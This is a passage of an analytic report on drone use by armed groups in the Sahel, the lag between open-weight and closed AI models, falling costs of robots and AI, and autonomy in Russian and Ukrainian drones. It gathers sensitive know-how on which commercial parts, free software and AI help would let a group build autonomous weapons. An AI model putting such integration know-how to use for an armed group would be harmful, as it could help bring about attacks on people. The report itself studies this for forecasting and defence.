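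Averages of this kind leave out techniques that haven't spread, because a lag can only be calculated once a second group adopts the technique. They therefore make capability seem to spread faster than it does. Lyammouri and Milnes say that the FLA has had drones guided by fibre-optic cable since July 2025, and a year later they still described the other groups as not having acquired them. (ADF's May 2026 article describes cable-guided drones as untried in the Sahel.) By July 2026, no other group in the region had launched anything like the attack on Gao. For a technique that does spread, a fair starting estimate of the lag is a few months to a year.

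### The busiest group has stopped advancing

JNIM carries out more drone attacks than any other group in the region, but Lyammouri and Milnes found that it had shown no new capability for more than a year. Its drones increasingly drop bombs. A drone that drops a bomb can return and fly again, while a kamikaze drone is destroyed in its first attack, so Lyammouri and Milnes infer that JNIM is saving its drones. They conclude that inventory, not capability, probably limits these groups.

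The numbers make that plausible. Footage the FLA released from the battle for Kidal, part of its joint offensive with JNIM in April 2026, shows only four strike runs, while Ukraine produced an estimated 2.2 million drones in 2024. An armed group in the desert has to smuggle in commercial models and refit them, and it has no industry to replace its losses.

But Lyammouri and Milnes don't apply the supply explanation consistently. They also attribute the small number of strikes at Kidal to a shortage of operators and unreliable aircraft. Pilots' skill seems to have been improving at the same time. Among attacks where they could judge the pilot, the share flown at a basic level fell from about 71 per cent in 2024 to 43 per cent in 2025, and the share flown at an advanced level rose from 3 to 16 per cent. Those figures probably overstate the pilots' skill, because a group is more likely to publish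 footage of good flying than bad. Drones and trained people may well both be scarce.

Events since July have made the plateau harder to interpret. In February 2026 Serwat wrote that JNIM did not tend to make kamikaze attacks, but by November analysts had told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the group had stepped them up during the year. In September kamikaze drones struck a military drone base at Sévaré, an attack that allAfrica's *Les jihadistes remettent la pression aux Fama et leurs alliés* (2026) attributes to JNIM. On 28 September an ambush that began with a drone attack killed at least four Russians near Niono, in central Mali, according to Noude's *AES : comment les djihadistes ont appris à frapper avec des drones* (2026).

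JNIM had used both methods before, so neither attack ends the plateau as Lyammouri and Milnes define it. However, if JNIM had been limited by the number of drones it had, a rise in one-way attacks suggests that it now has more. A forecaster who watches only for new techniques would miss that change, even though a larger supply of familiar drones could do more damage than a single novel one.

### Is the public record eighteen months out of date?

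Outsiders see little of how these groups prepare, so Lyammouri and Milnes estimated it by working backwards from each attack. They took Ukrainian figures for training hours, practice losses and support staff, then adjusted them for ten local conditions, such as heat, dust and access to flight simulators. Each adjustment has a best, central and worst case.

By this method, JNIM's first strike took about three months to prepare, and its cross-border assault of June 2025 took about fourteen. The Gao attack required roughly 8,600 hours of training and 180 practice drones. Preparation for it may have begun as early as July 2024, twenty months before the attack, when the FLA's predecessor had only just begun drone strikes. These estimates are the basis for the claim that a defender who plans from the strike record is eighteen months behind.

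Eighteen months is near the top of that range, so it suits a group's most ambitious project better than its typical attack. The figure also counts preparation time as time with the capability. A group that began training for a mass attack in July 2024 could not have launched one that August. For much of the period, the group had only an intention and a half-trained team, which defenders couldn't see.

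FLA spokesman Ramadane told Corey-Boulet and colleagues that the group first used kamikaze drones about ten months after its initial training. This figure is self-reported, but it doesn't depend on the model, and it falls comfortably between the modelled estimates for simple and complex attacks.

JNIM offers a rough test of the claim. If groups start developing their next capability before showing the current one, JNIM was already working on something new in June 2025, and with a lead of eighteen months it would become visible around December 2026. If nothing new appears in the following months, the eighteen-month figure will look too general. Until then, it is safer to assume that the public record lags behind what groups can do by three to twenty months, with the longest delays for the most complex attacks.

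### ACLED's counts, Colombia and the wider world

By mid-November 2026, ACLED had recorded 187 drone attacks by JNIM, 48 by the FLA and its predecessors, and 15 by ISWAP, according to Corey-Boulet and colleagues. The total of 250 is only five more than in Lyammouri and Milnes's dataset, although ACLED's period runs more than four months longer. ACLED apparently applies a stricter test or finds fewer cases.

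Growth rates are even more sensitive to such choices, so a trend is reliable only within one series that keeps the same definition. In October 2025 Lawfare put JNIM's total at 17 or more armed drone attacks. Comparing that with ACLED's 187 would imply an elevenfold rise in thirteen months. ACLED's own figures rule that out, because by early February 2026 Serwat was citing more than 100 cases of JNIM "drone violence". Yet Class FM's *How off-the-shelf drones are changing jihadist warfare in West Africa*, also citing ACLED after the Niamey attack, gives 70 JNIM strikes. The increase up to November is therefore either under 90 or well over 100, depending on which of these two earlier figures is comparable with the 187.

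Colombia shows how much a careful monitor can miss. The Guardian's *Drones reshape war in Colombia as deaths and injuries mount* (2026) gives two sets of figures:

| Year | Attacks recorded by ACLED | Attacks recorded by the defence ministry |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 | 0 |
| 2024 | 38 | 61 |
| 2025 | 149 | 333 |

Both series show a sharp rise, and the number of municipalities affected grew from 12 to 41 between 2024 and 2025. But ACLED's total fell from 62 per cent of the ministry's in 2024 to 45 per cent in 2025. The ministry may count more loosely, or monitors may fall behind as small attacks become common and newspapers stop reporting each one. If the second explanation is right, counts in northern Mali, where few journalists can travel, probably understate both the number of attacks and their growth.

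ACLED's *What's driving conflict today?* (2025) counts 469 non-state armed groups worldwide that used drones in attacks at least once in five years, 58 of them for the first time in 2025. Those 58 added about 14 per cent to the 411 earlier groups, whereas the previous four years had added more than a hundred a year on average. These figures are a poor fit for ACLED's description of the growth as exponential, although some of the 411 may have been using drones before the count began, which would inflate the early years. Even so, recent growth seems to come more from existing users flying more often than from new ones.

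The Sahel also accounts for only a small share of non-state drone attacks. *How Often Overlooked Non-State Actors Are Using Drones* (Horsey, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 90 per cent of them occurred in the Middle East and North Africa. Four timelines from one poor and thinly governed region may not predict how quickly a cartel or a better-funded movement would adopt the same techniques.

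### Videos, instructors and states

A group can learn from public material, from another group or from a government, and the forecast depends on which. Anyone can use public material, so a capability that spreads that way is close to generally available. A capability that depends on instructors will reach only the groups they train.

Rassler told ADF that African groups' innovation is "mostly homegrown" and that they can study the war in Ukraine on YouTube or Instagram. Milnes and Lyammouri (2025) suggested that JNIM might also be getting technical help from AI models that run offline, but their examples came from other conflicts, so this remains a guess. *The use of uncrewed aerial systems by non-State armed groups* (Estrada Bata and Morais Figueiredo, 2026) attributes rapid drone adoption in Myanmar to commercial parts, open-source knowledge and decentralised networks through which people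 share what they know.

There is firmer evidence that groups help one another. UN experts reported in 2025 that Islamic State had sent 13 trainers from the Middle East to teach drone skills to its affiliates in the region. This seems to conflict with Rassler's view that African groups need little guidance from the central leadership. ADF cites ACLED's finding that al-Shabaab in Somalia received weapons, including drones, from Yemen's Houthis in early 2026.

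The link between the FLA and JNIM is weaker than it looks. A commander, Colonel Hussein Ghulam, moved from the separatists to JNIM in mid-2024, and reports later linked him to a JNIM drone strike. Milnes and Lyammouri could not verify his role. JNIM had been dropping bombs from drones for about ten months before the separatists' first strike, so he can't have started JNIM's programme, though he may have helped improve it.

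Evidence of direct state help is strongest for the FLA. Ramadane says Ukrainians taught its members to use drones in 2023, on a 30-day course outside Mali. *Ukraine is fighting Russia anywhere it can* (Kottasová, 2026), a CNN report from September 2026, describes Ukrainian drone operators working in the African desert. About fifteen of them are with the FLA, training fighters and helping to run operations, according to the summary in allAfrica's *Who Wins From Ukraine's Drones in Mali?* (2026). One operator told CNN that he coordinates rebel operations remotely and that Ukrainians helped to take Kidal.

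The FLA denies that Ukrainians took a direct part in its operations, and on 2 November Ukraine's foreign ministry again rejected accusations that Ukraine supports illegal armed groups. The training is hard to doubt, since the FLA itself describes it. The operators' account of Kidal is less certain, because they had reason to overstate their role and JNIM attacked the town at the same time.

Help from the Ukrainian state may have saved the FLA some time. JNIM took 17 months to go from its first drone strike to its first FPV strike, while the FLA took 11, or 7 if the earlier date for its first FPV strike is right. Only the FLA went on to carry out a mass drone attack. But the FLA also started later, when FPV drones and advice about them were easier to find, so Ukrainian help does not explain the whole difference. JNIM is the better guide to what commodity components allow because nobody has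 shown that a state trained it, though Corey-Boulet and colleagues could not establish whether any of the FLA's training had reached JNIM second-hand.

### Pilots still fly nearly all of these drones

The ability to fly and arm cheap drones has spread through the Sahel much more than autonomy has. People pilot nearly all of these drones, and Lyammouri and Milnes, who measure progress by the number of pilots and their hours of training, describe no attack in which software chose the target. At Gao, 18 pilots reportedly flew the 25 drones. That gap isn't evidence of autonomy, because the attack came in two waves and some pilots could have flown in both.

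ADF claims that "in some recent attacks" groups have used AI-powered drones that find and attack targets without an operator, but it names no attack, group or date. The same article quotes Milnes and Lyammouri, who mention greater onboard autonomy only as something that "could emerge over time".

The most ambiguous evidence is FLA footage in which a drone appears to lock on to its target. Lyammouri and Milnes describe operators adjusting the lock after a first hit, as the target moves for cover, and treat this as a sign of the pilots' skill. If software was holding the lock, it was providing terminal guidance rather than selecting the target.

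## How quickly are AI models, robot software and robots becoming cheap and open?

To make its drones autonomous, an armed group would mainly need software that does the pilot's work, and much of that software is already free. Programs that recognise people in video or keep a drone in the air have been open for about a decade or longer. Open-weight language models, which can help someone connect such programs, trail the best closed models by roughly three to six months. Robots are getting cheaper too, but much more slowly than AI. Researchers test language models constantly, but the evidence on robots is little more than a list of launch prices.

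### How far behind are open-weight models?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has made the most careful estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed models, whose developers keep the trained parameters private. It found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. It compared them on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard tests) into one score.

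For each day in that period, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model released so far. They found the most recent date on which the leading closed model was not significantly better, and counted the days since. Because test scores are uncertain, they recalculated the index many times from random samples of the results. If the open model beat a closed one in at least 5 per cent of those samples, they treated the two as level.

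That rule is generous. If an open model must have the higher score outright, the average lag grows to six months. The choice of rule matters for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released on 20 April 2026. It scored 151.6, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153.5 the previous November, so on scores alone Kimi was at least five months behind. But the plausible ranges are 148 to 159 for Kimi and 151 to 161 for Gemini, so it is hard to be sure that Gemini was better at all.

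The size of the gap also suggests that four months is a low estimate. The gap averaged eight points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI itself gives two reasons the true lag may be longer. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, probably because their developers tune them more aggressively for the public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models.

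Later figures are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the gap at five ECI points on 1 September and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind in the length of task they can complete. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind on 3 December, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

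Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot released it on 4 November. The other flagship releases that Raschka lists were 71 to 175 days behind when they came out. A lag is shortest on release day, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. A day-by-day average includes that wait, so it is the better guide to what a group could download on a day it chooses.

The short lag also depends on a few Chinese companies. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on the same date. If the Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, the lag could double even if the underlying technology stayed the same. Governments could also change the lag. Mozilla notes that Washington debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 but decided against it.

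General scores probably overstate how good open models are at the skills that matter for robots. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models lag closed ones by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning, in which models look for mistakes in photographs of IKEA furniture. The best score on that test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months. Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2* tests whether models can draw a floor plan from photographs of an apartment. The best closed model has matched the human score, while the open-weight Kimi K3 ranks twentieth of the 34 models on the chart.

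### Is the gap closing?

Extending a trend line can easily project a gap of zero. In June 2026, Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a line to the lag on Artificial Analysis's main index and extended it to zero on 3 December 2026. Raschka later calculated a lag of 93 days for that same date on a related index.

Dborin did not believe the line either. Dborin repeated the exercise on 18 separate benchmarks and found an average lag of just under five months, which hardly changed over the whole period. Much of the apparent convergence on the main index came from coding.

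Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that open developers are getting faster at matching closed models. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. This took 8.5 months in the second era, which began with models that reason through a problem before answering, and 4.8 months in the third, which began with models that carry out long tasks on a computer. They conclude that the time halves with every era.

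Three eras give only two ratios, and the second depends on which model we measure from. Cloutier and colleagues measure from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, although OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, and using that figure would make the improvement less than a third.

Their measure also tracks how long open developers take to match a given model, while the leaders keep releasing newer ones. OpenAI and Anthropic released a model every 51 days on average in the third era, compared with every 120 days in the second, so open developers could match each model sooner and still remain just as far behind the newest one. This seems to have happened. Epoch's average lag was three months from January 2023 to October 2025 and four months in early 2026, and forecasters have little reason to assume it will shrink.

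### What can one gaming card run?

Anyone may download the best open models, but few people own a computer that can run them. Ergo, for example, has about 1.1 trillion parameters. With the usual compression, the parameters alone would fill the memory of about nineteen top-end gaming graphics cards.

An August 2025 estimate from Epoch AI is closer to what a small group could run by itself. Venkat Somala and Luke Emberson calculated the largest model that would fit in the memory of the best gaming card of the day. The limit was about 28 billion parameters for Nvidia's RTX 4090 and 40 billion for its successor, the RTX 5090, which they priced at under $2,500. They then fitted one trend line to the best scores of models under the limit and another to the best scores of any model, and took the average distance between the lines as the lag.

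| Measure | Average lag of models that fit on one card |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (composite) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users vote for the answer they prefer) | 12.4 months |

The first three results agree partly because the composite includes the other two tests. The fourth, from LM Arena, may be the best guide to practical use, since small models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks and LM Arena users ask about a wide range of topics. But small models were gaining 125 points a year on LM Arena while the frontier gained 80. If those trends continued, models that run on a gaming card would match the frontier in 2027, though this extrapolation is about as unreliable as the one that reached zero on 3 December.

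The estimate is now sixteen months old. If the lag has held, one gaming card can run models about as good as the best available at some point between December 2025 and June 2026. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* describes such models as accessible to billions of people, which overstates access given the card's price. An armed group could easily afford one, though, given what Islamic State spent on its drones. Gaming cards are made for desktop computers, so the lag applies to the help a group could get from AI at its base, not to what a small drone could carry.

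### The falling cost of a fixed level of performance

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks. It fell by about 47 per cent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75 per cent on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, another matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

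Prices fall fastest just after a level of performance first appears, by 66 per cent a quarter, and the rate slows to 32 per cent a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that a company can charge a premium for a new capability until competitors match it. Applying the 13-fold rate to something models have been able to do for years would therefore overestimate the fall in price.

Other estimates differ widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an estimate of about threefold a year on a set of competition mathematics problems, and others of up to a thousandfold, depending on the level of performance. The benchmarks behind the 13-fold figure cover mathematics, science and games such as chess (Roodman, *The plunging price of thought*, 2026), and none involves a camera or a motor.

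Most of these are also prices that companies charge to run a model on their own computers, and companies may sell below cost to win customers. A group with its own card pays for the card once and then pays for electricity. Falling prices matter more for large jobs, such as having AI agents write and debug software for days.

### The access effect and the performance effect

Cheaper computing helps different actors in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, because that level now costs less. The performance effect gives every actor more performance for the same money.

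Suppose training a model to some level of performance costs $100 million, and efficiency then improves tenfold. Smaller companies can now reach that level for $10 million, while a leading company that still has $100 million to spend gets a model that would previously have cost $1 billion. More generally, if performance is *f*(*E* × *I*), where *E* is efficiency and *I* is investment, a rise in *E* lowers the investment needed for any fixed performance and raises the performance that any fixed investment buys.

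For commodity autonomy, the access effect matters more, because the capability needed to find and follow a vehicle does not rise when a laboratory builds something better. A steady lag of four months only delays other people's access to each capability by about four months. The leaders' advantage matters if they, or the governments they work with, use it to build defences during those months.

Open weights speed up the access effect considerably. In Pilz, Heim and Brown's example, a second actor gets the capability when it can afford to train its own model. A group that downloads a model skips the training, so everyone with suitable hardware gains the capability on the day the weights are released.

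### Is language-model lag the right measure?

Recognising and tracking a target takes only a small vision model, and developers have published good ones since the mid-2010s. Joseph Redmon, who created one of the most popular, announced in 2020 that he had stopped doing computer vision research because of its military uses and its effect on privacy. These models now run on very modest hardware. According to Mozilla, farmers in East Africa use one on a phone, without a signal, to diagnose diseased cassava leaves.

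The lag for basic recognition has therefore been close to zero for about ten years, yet commodity drones that choose their own targets have not become common among armed groups. Lack of access to a recognition model can't have been the main obstacle. Unreliability may have been one, since a model that performs well on clear photographs can fail in smoke or poor light. Published lags don't measure reliability in such conditions.

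Large models that reason about what they see could eventually help, but they are slow. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores about 80 per cent on the furniture test but still isn't fast enough to guide someone through the assembly in real time, according to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now tell you exactly where you screwed up* (2026). A moving machine would need answers even faster.

Language models matter here mainly because they write code. They can also explain unfamiliar equipment, work out why two programs won't exchange data, and suggest a fix. The four-month lag is best read as the delay before anyone can download a model that offers this kind of help and use it without the developer's supervision.

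### Robot software

Researchers and companies use the same basic open robotics software as hobbyists, so there is no lag to measure between them. The open autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 have been free for more than a decade, and so has the Robot Operating System, a framework that lets a robot's sensors, motors and planning software exchange data. Since these programs are already free, the only trends left to measure are how much they can do and how easily a beginner can use them.

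Robot foundation models are newer. They learn from large collections of robot recordings to turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into movements, and their developers hope they will handle unfamiliar tasks and places. In 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence tested its π0.5 model on household chores in homes that were not in its training data, and it later published the weights. The robot could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in these homes, but the company acknowledged that it still often made mistakes.

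Published demonstrations are a poor basis for estimating a trend, because each developer picks its own robots, rooms and definition of success. To address this, the American research institute Ai2 released *ToyBlocks* in November 2026. It is an open simulator, with code, data and trained models, in which a robot arm handles toy blocks on a table. Researchers can generate new tasks automatically and compare models under the same conditions. This should eventually make progress on unfamiliar tasks easier to measure, though success with simulated blocks is weak evidence of how a robot would perform on a real street.

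General models may matter more for robots than specialised ones. On Andon Labs' floor-plan test, Google's specialised Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 ranks 32nd of 34, well below Kimi K3 and most other general models. Robot models aren't mainly meant for drawing floor plans, so the result shows only that a model labelled for robotics doesn't necessarily understand space better than a general one.

Progress on robot arms is also of limited use for predicting drone attacks. A drone doesn't need hands to fly to a place and follow something, and open autopilots already handle the flying. Foundation models would matter more for machines that must open doors, climb stairs or pick things up, so a forecast should probably give flying and walking machines separate dates.

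### Robots and drones

DJI launched its first Phantom drone at $679 in 2013 and the Neo at $199 in 2024. The Neo is much smaller and can carry almost nothing, but it takes off from a palm and follows its owner without a controller. DJI's entry price fell by about a tenth a year over that period, while the cost of achieving a given AI benchmark score falls by more than a tenth a month.

Small onboard computers have fallen in price faster. In December 2024 Nvidia halved the price of its entry-level robot computer from $499 to $249 and made it faster. Such a computer can run a small vision model, but not the language models that need a gaming card.

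Prices have fallen furthest for walking robots, which started out much more expensive. The American company Boston Dynamics began selling its four-legged robot Spot for $74,500 in 2020. Its Chinese competitor Unitree launched a smaller robot dog at $1,600 in 2023, a humanoid at $16,000 in 2024 and a lighter humanoid at $5,900 in 2025.

These are launch prices for different machines, so they don't form a proper price series. A cheaper robot is usually smaller and weaker, and manufacturers often charge much more for a version that the owner can program. According to RoboHorizon's *Anthropic's Claude AI Teaches a Robot Dog New Tricks* (2025), the robot dog in the Anthropic experiment described below cost $16,900. That is ten times Unitree's advertised entry price.

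Robots are unlikely to get cheaper as fast as AI, because they contain motors, frames and batteries. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of achieving a given level of AI performance has fallen 18 times faster than the price of lithium batteries and six times faster than the price of computing. Price may not be what limits access to drones anyway, since groups in the Sahel that have to smuggle them in would gain little from a lower retail price.

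### Project Fetch

If the components are cheap or free, the limiting factor is integrating them, and few people have tried to measure how much AI helps with that. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so in August 2025. Its *Project Fetch* (2025) describes an experiment with eight Anthropic researchers, none of them an expert in robotics. The organisers randomly divided them into two teams and asked both to program a robot dog to fetch a beach ball. One team could use Claude, and the other had only the internet.

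The team with Claude completed more of the tasks and took about half as long. Only that team made substantial progress towards the final goal, which was for the dog to find and retrieve the ball without human control. RoboHorizon reports that Claude was particularly useful for sorting through conflicting advice online and for debugging the code that connected the team's computers to the robot's sensors. Recordings of the team without Claude contained significantly more expressions of confusion and negative emotion.

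The team without Claude got stuck connecting to the robot, before it had started any robotics work. This is a typical integration problem, in which the robot and the computers each worked but were hard to connect. People who worry about AI models that could control weapons may be underrating more ordinary help, such as getting a beginner past a badly documented connection at the start of a project.

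The experiment is a weak measurement because it compared only two teams, and one unusually good programmer could account for much of the difference. The participants were employees of an AI company, who presumably knew how to use Claude well and how to write software. A modestly skilled armed group might gain more from the help because it knows less, or gain less because it could not tell when the model was wrong. Anthropic was also testing its own product, although it had little commercial reason to show that its model could help with something dangerous.

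Before the experiment, the organisers checked whether Claude Opus 4.1, the model of the time, could do the tasks by itself. "Unquestionably, it could not," wrote Ilie, Freeman and Troy, who described the follow-up. The model stalled at the same point as the team without Claude.

Less than a year later, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, programmed the robot dog about 20 times faster than the best human team had with Opus 4.1, according to Backlist's *Anthropic's Project Fetch* (2026). The dog still failed to fetch the ball, so a forecaster who looked only at programming speed would have predicted too early a date for a robot that could do the whole task.

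Anthropic has since moved on to flight tests. It chose "a simple locate-and-follow task used in aerial surveillance" because retrieving a beach ball was neither very practical nor very worrying, and it reports rapid progress across successive models. The task closely resembles the harmless test of availability proposed earlier, but Anthropic is measuring what its own models can do. A test of availability would give ordinary people an open-weight model and a fixed budget.

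An open-weight model good enough to repeat Project Fetch probably exists. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, published in July 2025, scores slightly above Opus 4.1 on Epoch's index. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores higher on Artificial Analysis's index than any public model had before September 2026, including April's Opus 4.7. These general scores may not carry over to robots, and neither open model would fit on one gaming card. Repeating the experiment with an open model would show how much of the help is already available to anyone, and it would cost little more than the robot dog.

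### The trends side by side

| Component | Trend | Latest value | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight language models | Lag roughly steady since 2023 | Four months on average in early 2026 (Epoch AI); 93 days on 3 December 2026 (Raschka) | Open models do worse on private tests, and a few Chinese companies produce the best ones |
| Models that fit on one gaming card | Followed the frontier within about a year | 6 to 12 months behind in August 2025 (Epoch AI) | Sixteen months old; small models may be tuned for benchmarks |
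| Cost of a fixed AI performance | Down about 13-fold a year | Four hundredths of a cent for a science question that cost 30 cents in January 2025 (Roodman and Bye) | No robot tasks, and other estimates range from 3-fold to 1,000-fold |
| Small vision models | Open since the mid-2010s | Free, and able to run on a phone | Reliability outside good conditions |
| Autopilots and control frameworks | Free for more than a decade | Free | Price can't show how easily beginners could use them |
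| Robot foundation models | Open versions now exist | Household chores in unfamiliar homes, with frequent mistakes (2025) | Developers choose their own tests |
| Consumer drones | Entry price down about a tenth a year | $199 (2024) | The cheapest models carry almost nothing |
| Small onboard computers | Entry price halved in December 2024 | $249 (2024) | One manufacturer's list price |
| Walking robots | Large falls since 2020 | $1,600 for a robot dog (2023); $5,900 for a humanoid (2025) | Programmable versions can cost ten times as much |
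| AI help with integration | From helping a team to working alone in under a year | About 20 times faster than the best assisted team, but no ball fetched (Backlist) | Two teams of AI company staff, and closed models |

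## How much autonomy have armies got from commercial parts?

By late 2026, Russia and Ukraine had turned commercial parts and free software into drones that can navigate without satellite signals and steer themselves into a target that a person has chosen. Drones that choose their own targets are still rare, and drones that coordinate with one another usually fly in groups of three. The war is the largest test so far of whether anyone can integrate commodity components into autonomous weapons. Both countries have money, engineers and daily feedback from combat, so an armed group starting from the same parts would probably make slower progress.

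Drones dominate the fighting, but people fly most of them. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent (Thomas, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 paper from a Washington think tank, puts it at roughly 80 per cent on both sides. Neither figure measures autonomy. The CSIS paper counts three to six people involved in a single FPV drone strike, and Cyprus Mail's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts new paradigm of warfare* (2026), a Reuters story from June, says drones are "still mostly flown by pilots".

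| Function | Use in late 2026 | Published success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation without satellite signals | Common on both sides | No general figure |
| Terminal guidance | Common | 70–80 per cent, from Ukrainian officers and manufacturers (2025) |
| Machine choice of target | Rare and disputed | None found |
| Coordination among drones | Small groups, usually of three | None found |

### Why jamming creates demand for autonomy

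An ordinary drone needs a constant radio link to its pilot, and both armies jam those links heavily. Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer who flew with a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025, became disillusioned because jamming threw so many drones off course. Axe (2026) argues in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* that terminal guidance has since largely solved the problem, because it lets the drone finish its attack after the pilot loses contact.

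Developers and soldiers gave Euromaidan Press other reasons for making drones autonomous (*Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*). Ukraine is short of soldiers, and one operator could direct several autonomous drones. Russia also hunts drone pilots, who would be safer if they could launch from further away.

But drones that trail a fibre-optic cable are a simpler answer to jamming than autonomy, because jamming can't affect the cable. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) reports that both armies turned to these drones when early machine vision proved unreliable. The FLA in Mali reportedly has them already. An armed group that starts to lose drones to jamming may therefore buy cable before it tries to build anything autonomous, and a group whose enemies seldom jam has less reason to do either.

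### Navigation without satellite signals

A drone can work out its position by comparing what its camera sees with stored images of the ground. Ukraine uses this method near the front and for strikes deep inside Russia. Russia began developing similar systems in 2023 and now has drones and cruise missiles that navigate without satellites, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*.

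The most recent official figure on results is for cargo delivery. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, November 2026) describes a system that plans routes for a group of drones and flies them without GPS until an operator takes over for the final minutes. The ministry credits it with helping one battalion double its deliveries within a month. The figure measures cargo delivered, not the share of flights that arrive, and it comes from a ministry that is promoting the technology and wants to expand it.

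Tracing work shows how much of this hardware is commercial. In November 2022 Conflict Armament Research, the organisation that traced Islamic State's drones, reported on four Iranian-designed drones recovered in Ukraine. It documented 495 components from more than 70 manufacturers in 13 countries and territories. US-based companies had made 82 per cent of these components. In August 2023 its investigators examined two more drones, probably built in Russia. A third of the components they traced dated from 2020 to 2023, and 12 dated from after the invasion began.

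Sanctions had evidently not cut Russia off from commercial electronics. However, most of these drones were of the Shahed type, which typically flies to coordinates stored before launch, so they are evidence about access to parts, not about machine targeting. States also designed and assembled them. A group that could buy all 495 components would still need the design, a factory and people who know how to make the parts work together.

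### Terminal guidance

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 CSIS study by Kateryna Bondar, gives the most widely useful success rate. She found that autonomous navigation, including guidance over the last stretch before the target, raised the share of successful strikes from around 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Units could often destroy a target with one or two drones instead of eight or nine.

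These numbers are consistent with each other, but that may be because they came from the same people. At a success rate of 12 per cent, a unit needs about eight drones for each hit, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than one and a half. Bondar interviewed Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers, and the manufacturers had products to sell. She calls the improvement three- to fourfold, although the midpoints of her ranges imply fivefold. Ukrainian forces also expected a hit only within a "reasonable radius", not on a particular part of the target.

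In the same year, the Institute for the Study of War reported that a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing drones with machine vision for almost two years called the technology "raw". He said that it normally worked on fixed-wing drones but did poorly on small ones near the front, whose cameras could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Bondar's interviewees gave an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat. The two accounts probably describe different cameras and aircraft. If so, good equipment achieves 70–80 per cent and cheap equipment does worse.

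The use of AI-enhanced drones has grown quickly. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 of them, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using such drones at scale. Axe dates large-scale use to 2025 for FPV drones and to spring 2026 for larger drones that attack supply routes up to about 150 miles behind the front. Euromaidan Press had warned in an earlier article, *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, that Ukraine's AI drones couldn't yet hit moving trucks, but by spring 2026 they were hitting supply convoys.

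Ukrainian forces demonstrated drones with machine vision in March 2024. If both the institute and Axe are right, large-scale use followed 15 to 21 months later on FPVs and about two years later on the larger drones. Those lags occurred in a country at war, with hundreds of companies competing to help.

Operation Spiderweb shows how easily people can confuse this kind of autonomy with machine targeting. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service attacked Russian air bases with small drones it had smuggled into the country. Footage showed the interface of ArduPilot, the free autopilot. President Volodymyr Zelensky said 117 drones took part, with a corresponding number of operators. People flew the drones remotely, though in some cases onboard software completed the approach to an aircraft.

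The operation is good evidence that free software can fly a weapon in a major attack. Each drone still had a pilot, though, so it is weak evidence about autonomy. An intelligence service planned the operation, which took more than 18 months by Zelensky's account.

### Machine choice of target

Experts disagree about whether either army has fielded a drone that finds, selects and attacks a target by itself. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Bondar and Matt Mande, states that nobody has fielded true autonomy from start to finish on the drone itself, and that Russia's V2U drone has come closest, but later states that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems". In April 2026 Bondar had written that Russia had "likely" fielded one in combat, according to eNCA's *Sci-fi or battlefield reality?*.

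The best evidence of scale comes from a Ukrainian electronic warfare specialist whom the Institute for the Study of War cited in 2025. He described Russian drones, probably V2Us, that carried a commercial Nvidia computing module. They reportedly detected, classified and selected targets, and could strike without an operator's approval. He said Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day in test groups, a tiny fraction of the thousands of drones each side launches daily. It is also hard to tell from a recovered drone whether its operators had used all its features, as with the Kargu-2 in Libya.

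Russia has continued since then, striking Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance. Kryzhanivska writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, but this does not establish that the drones used against Kyiv chose their own targets.

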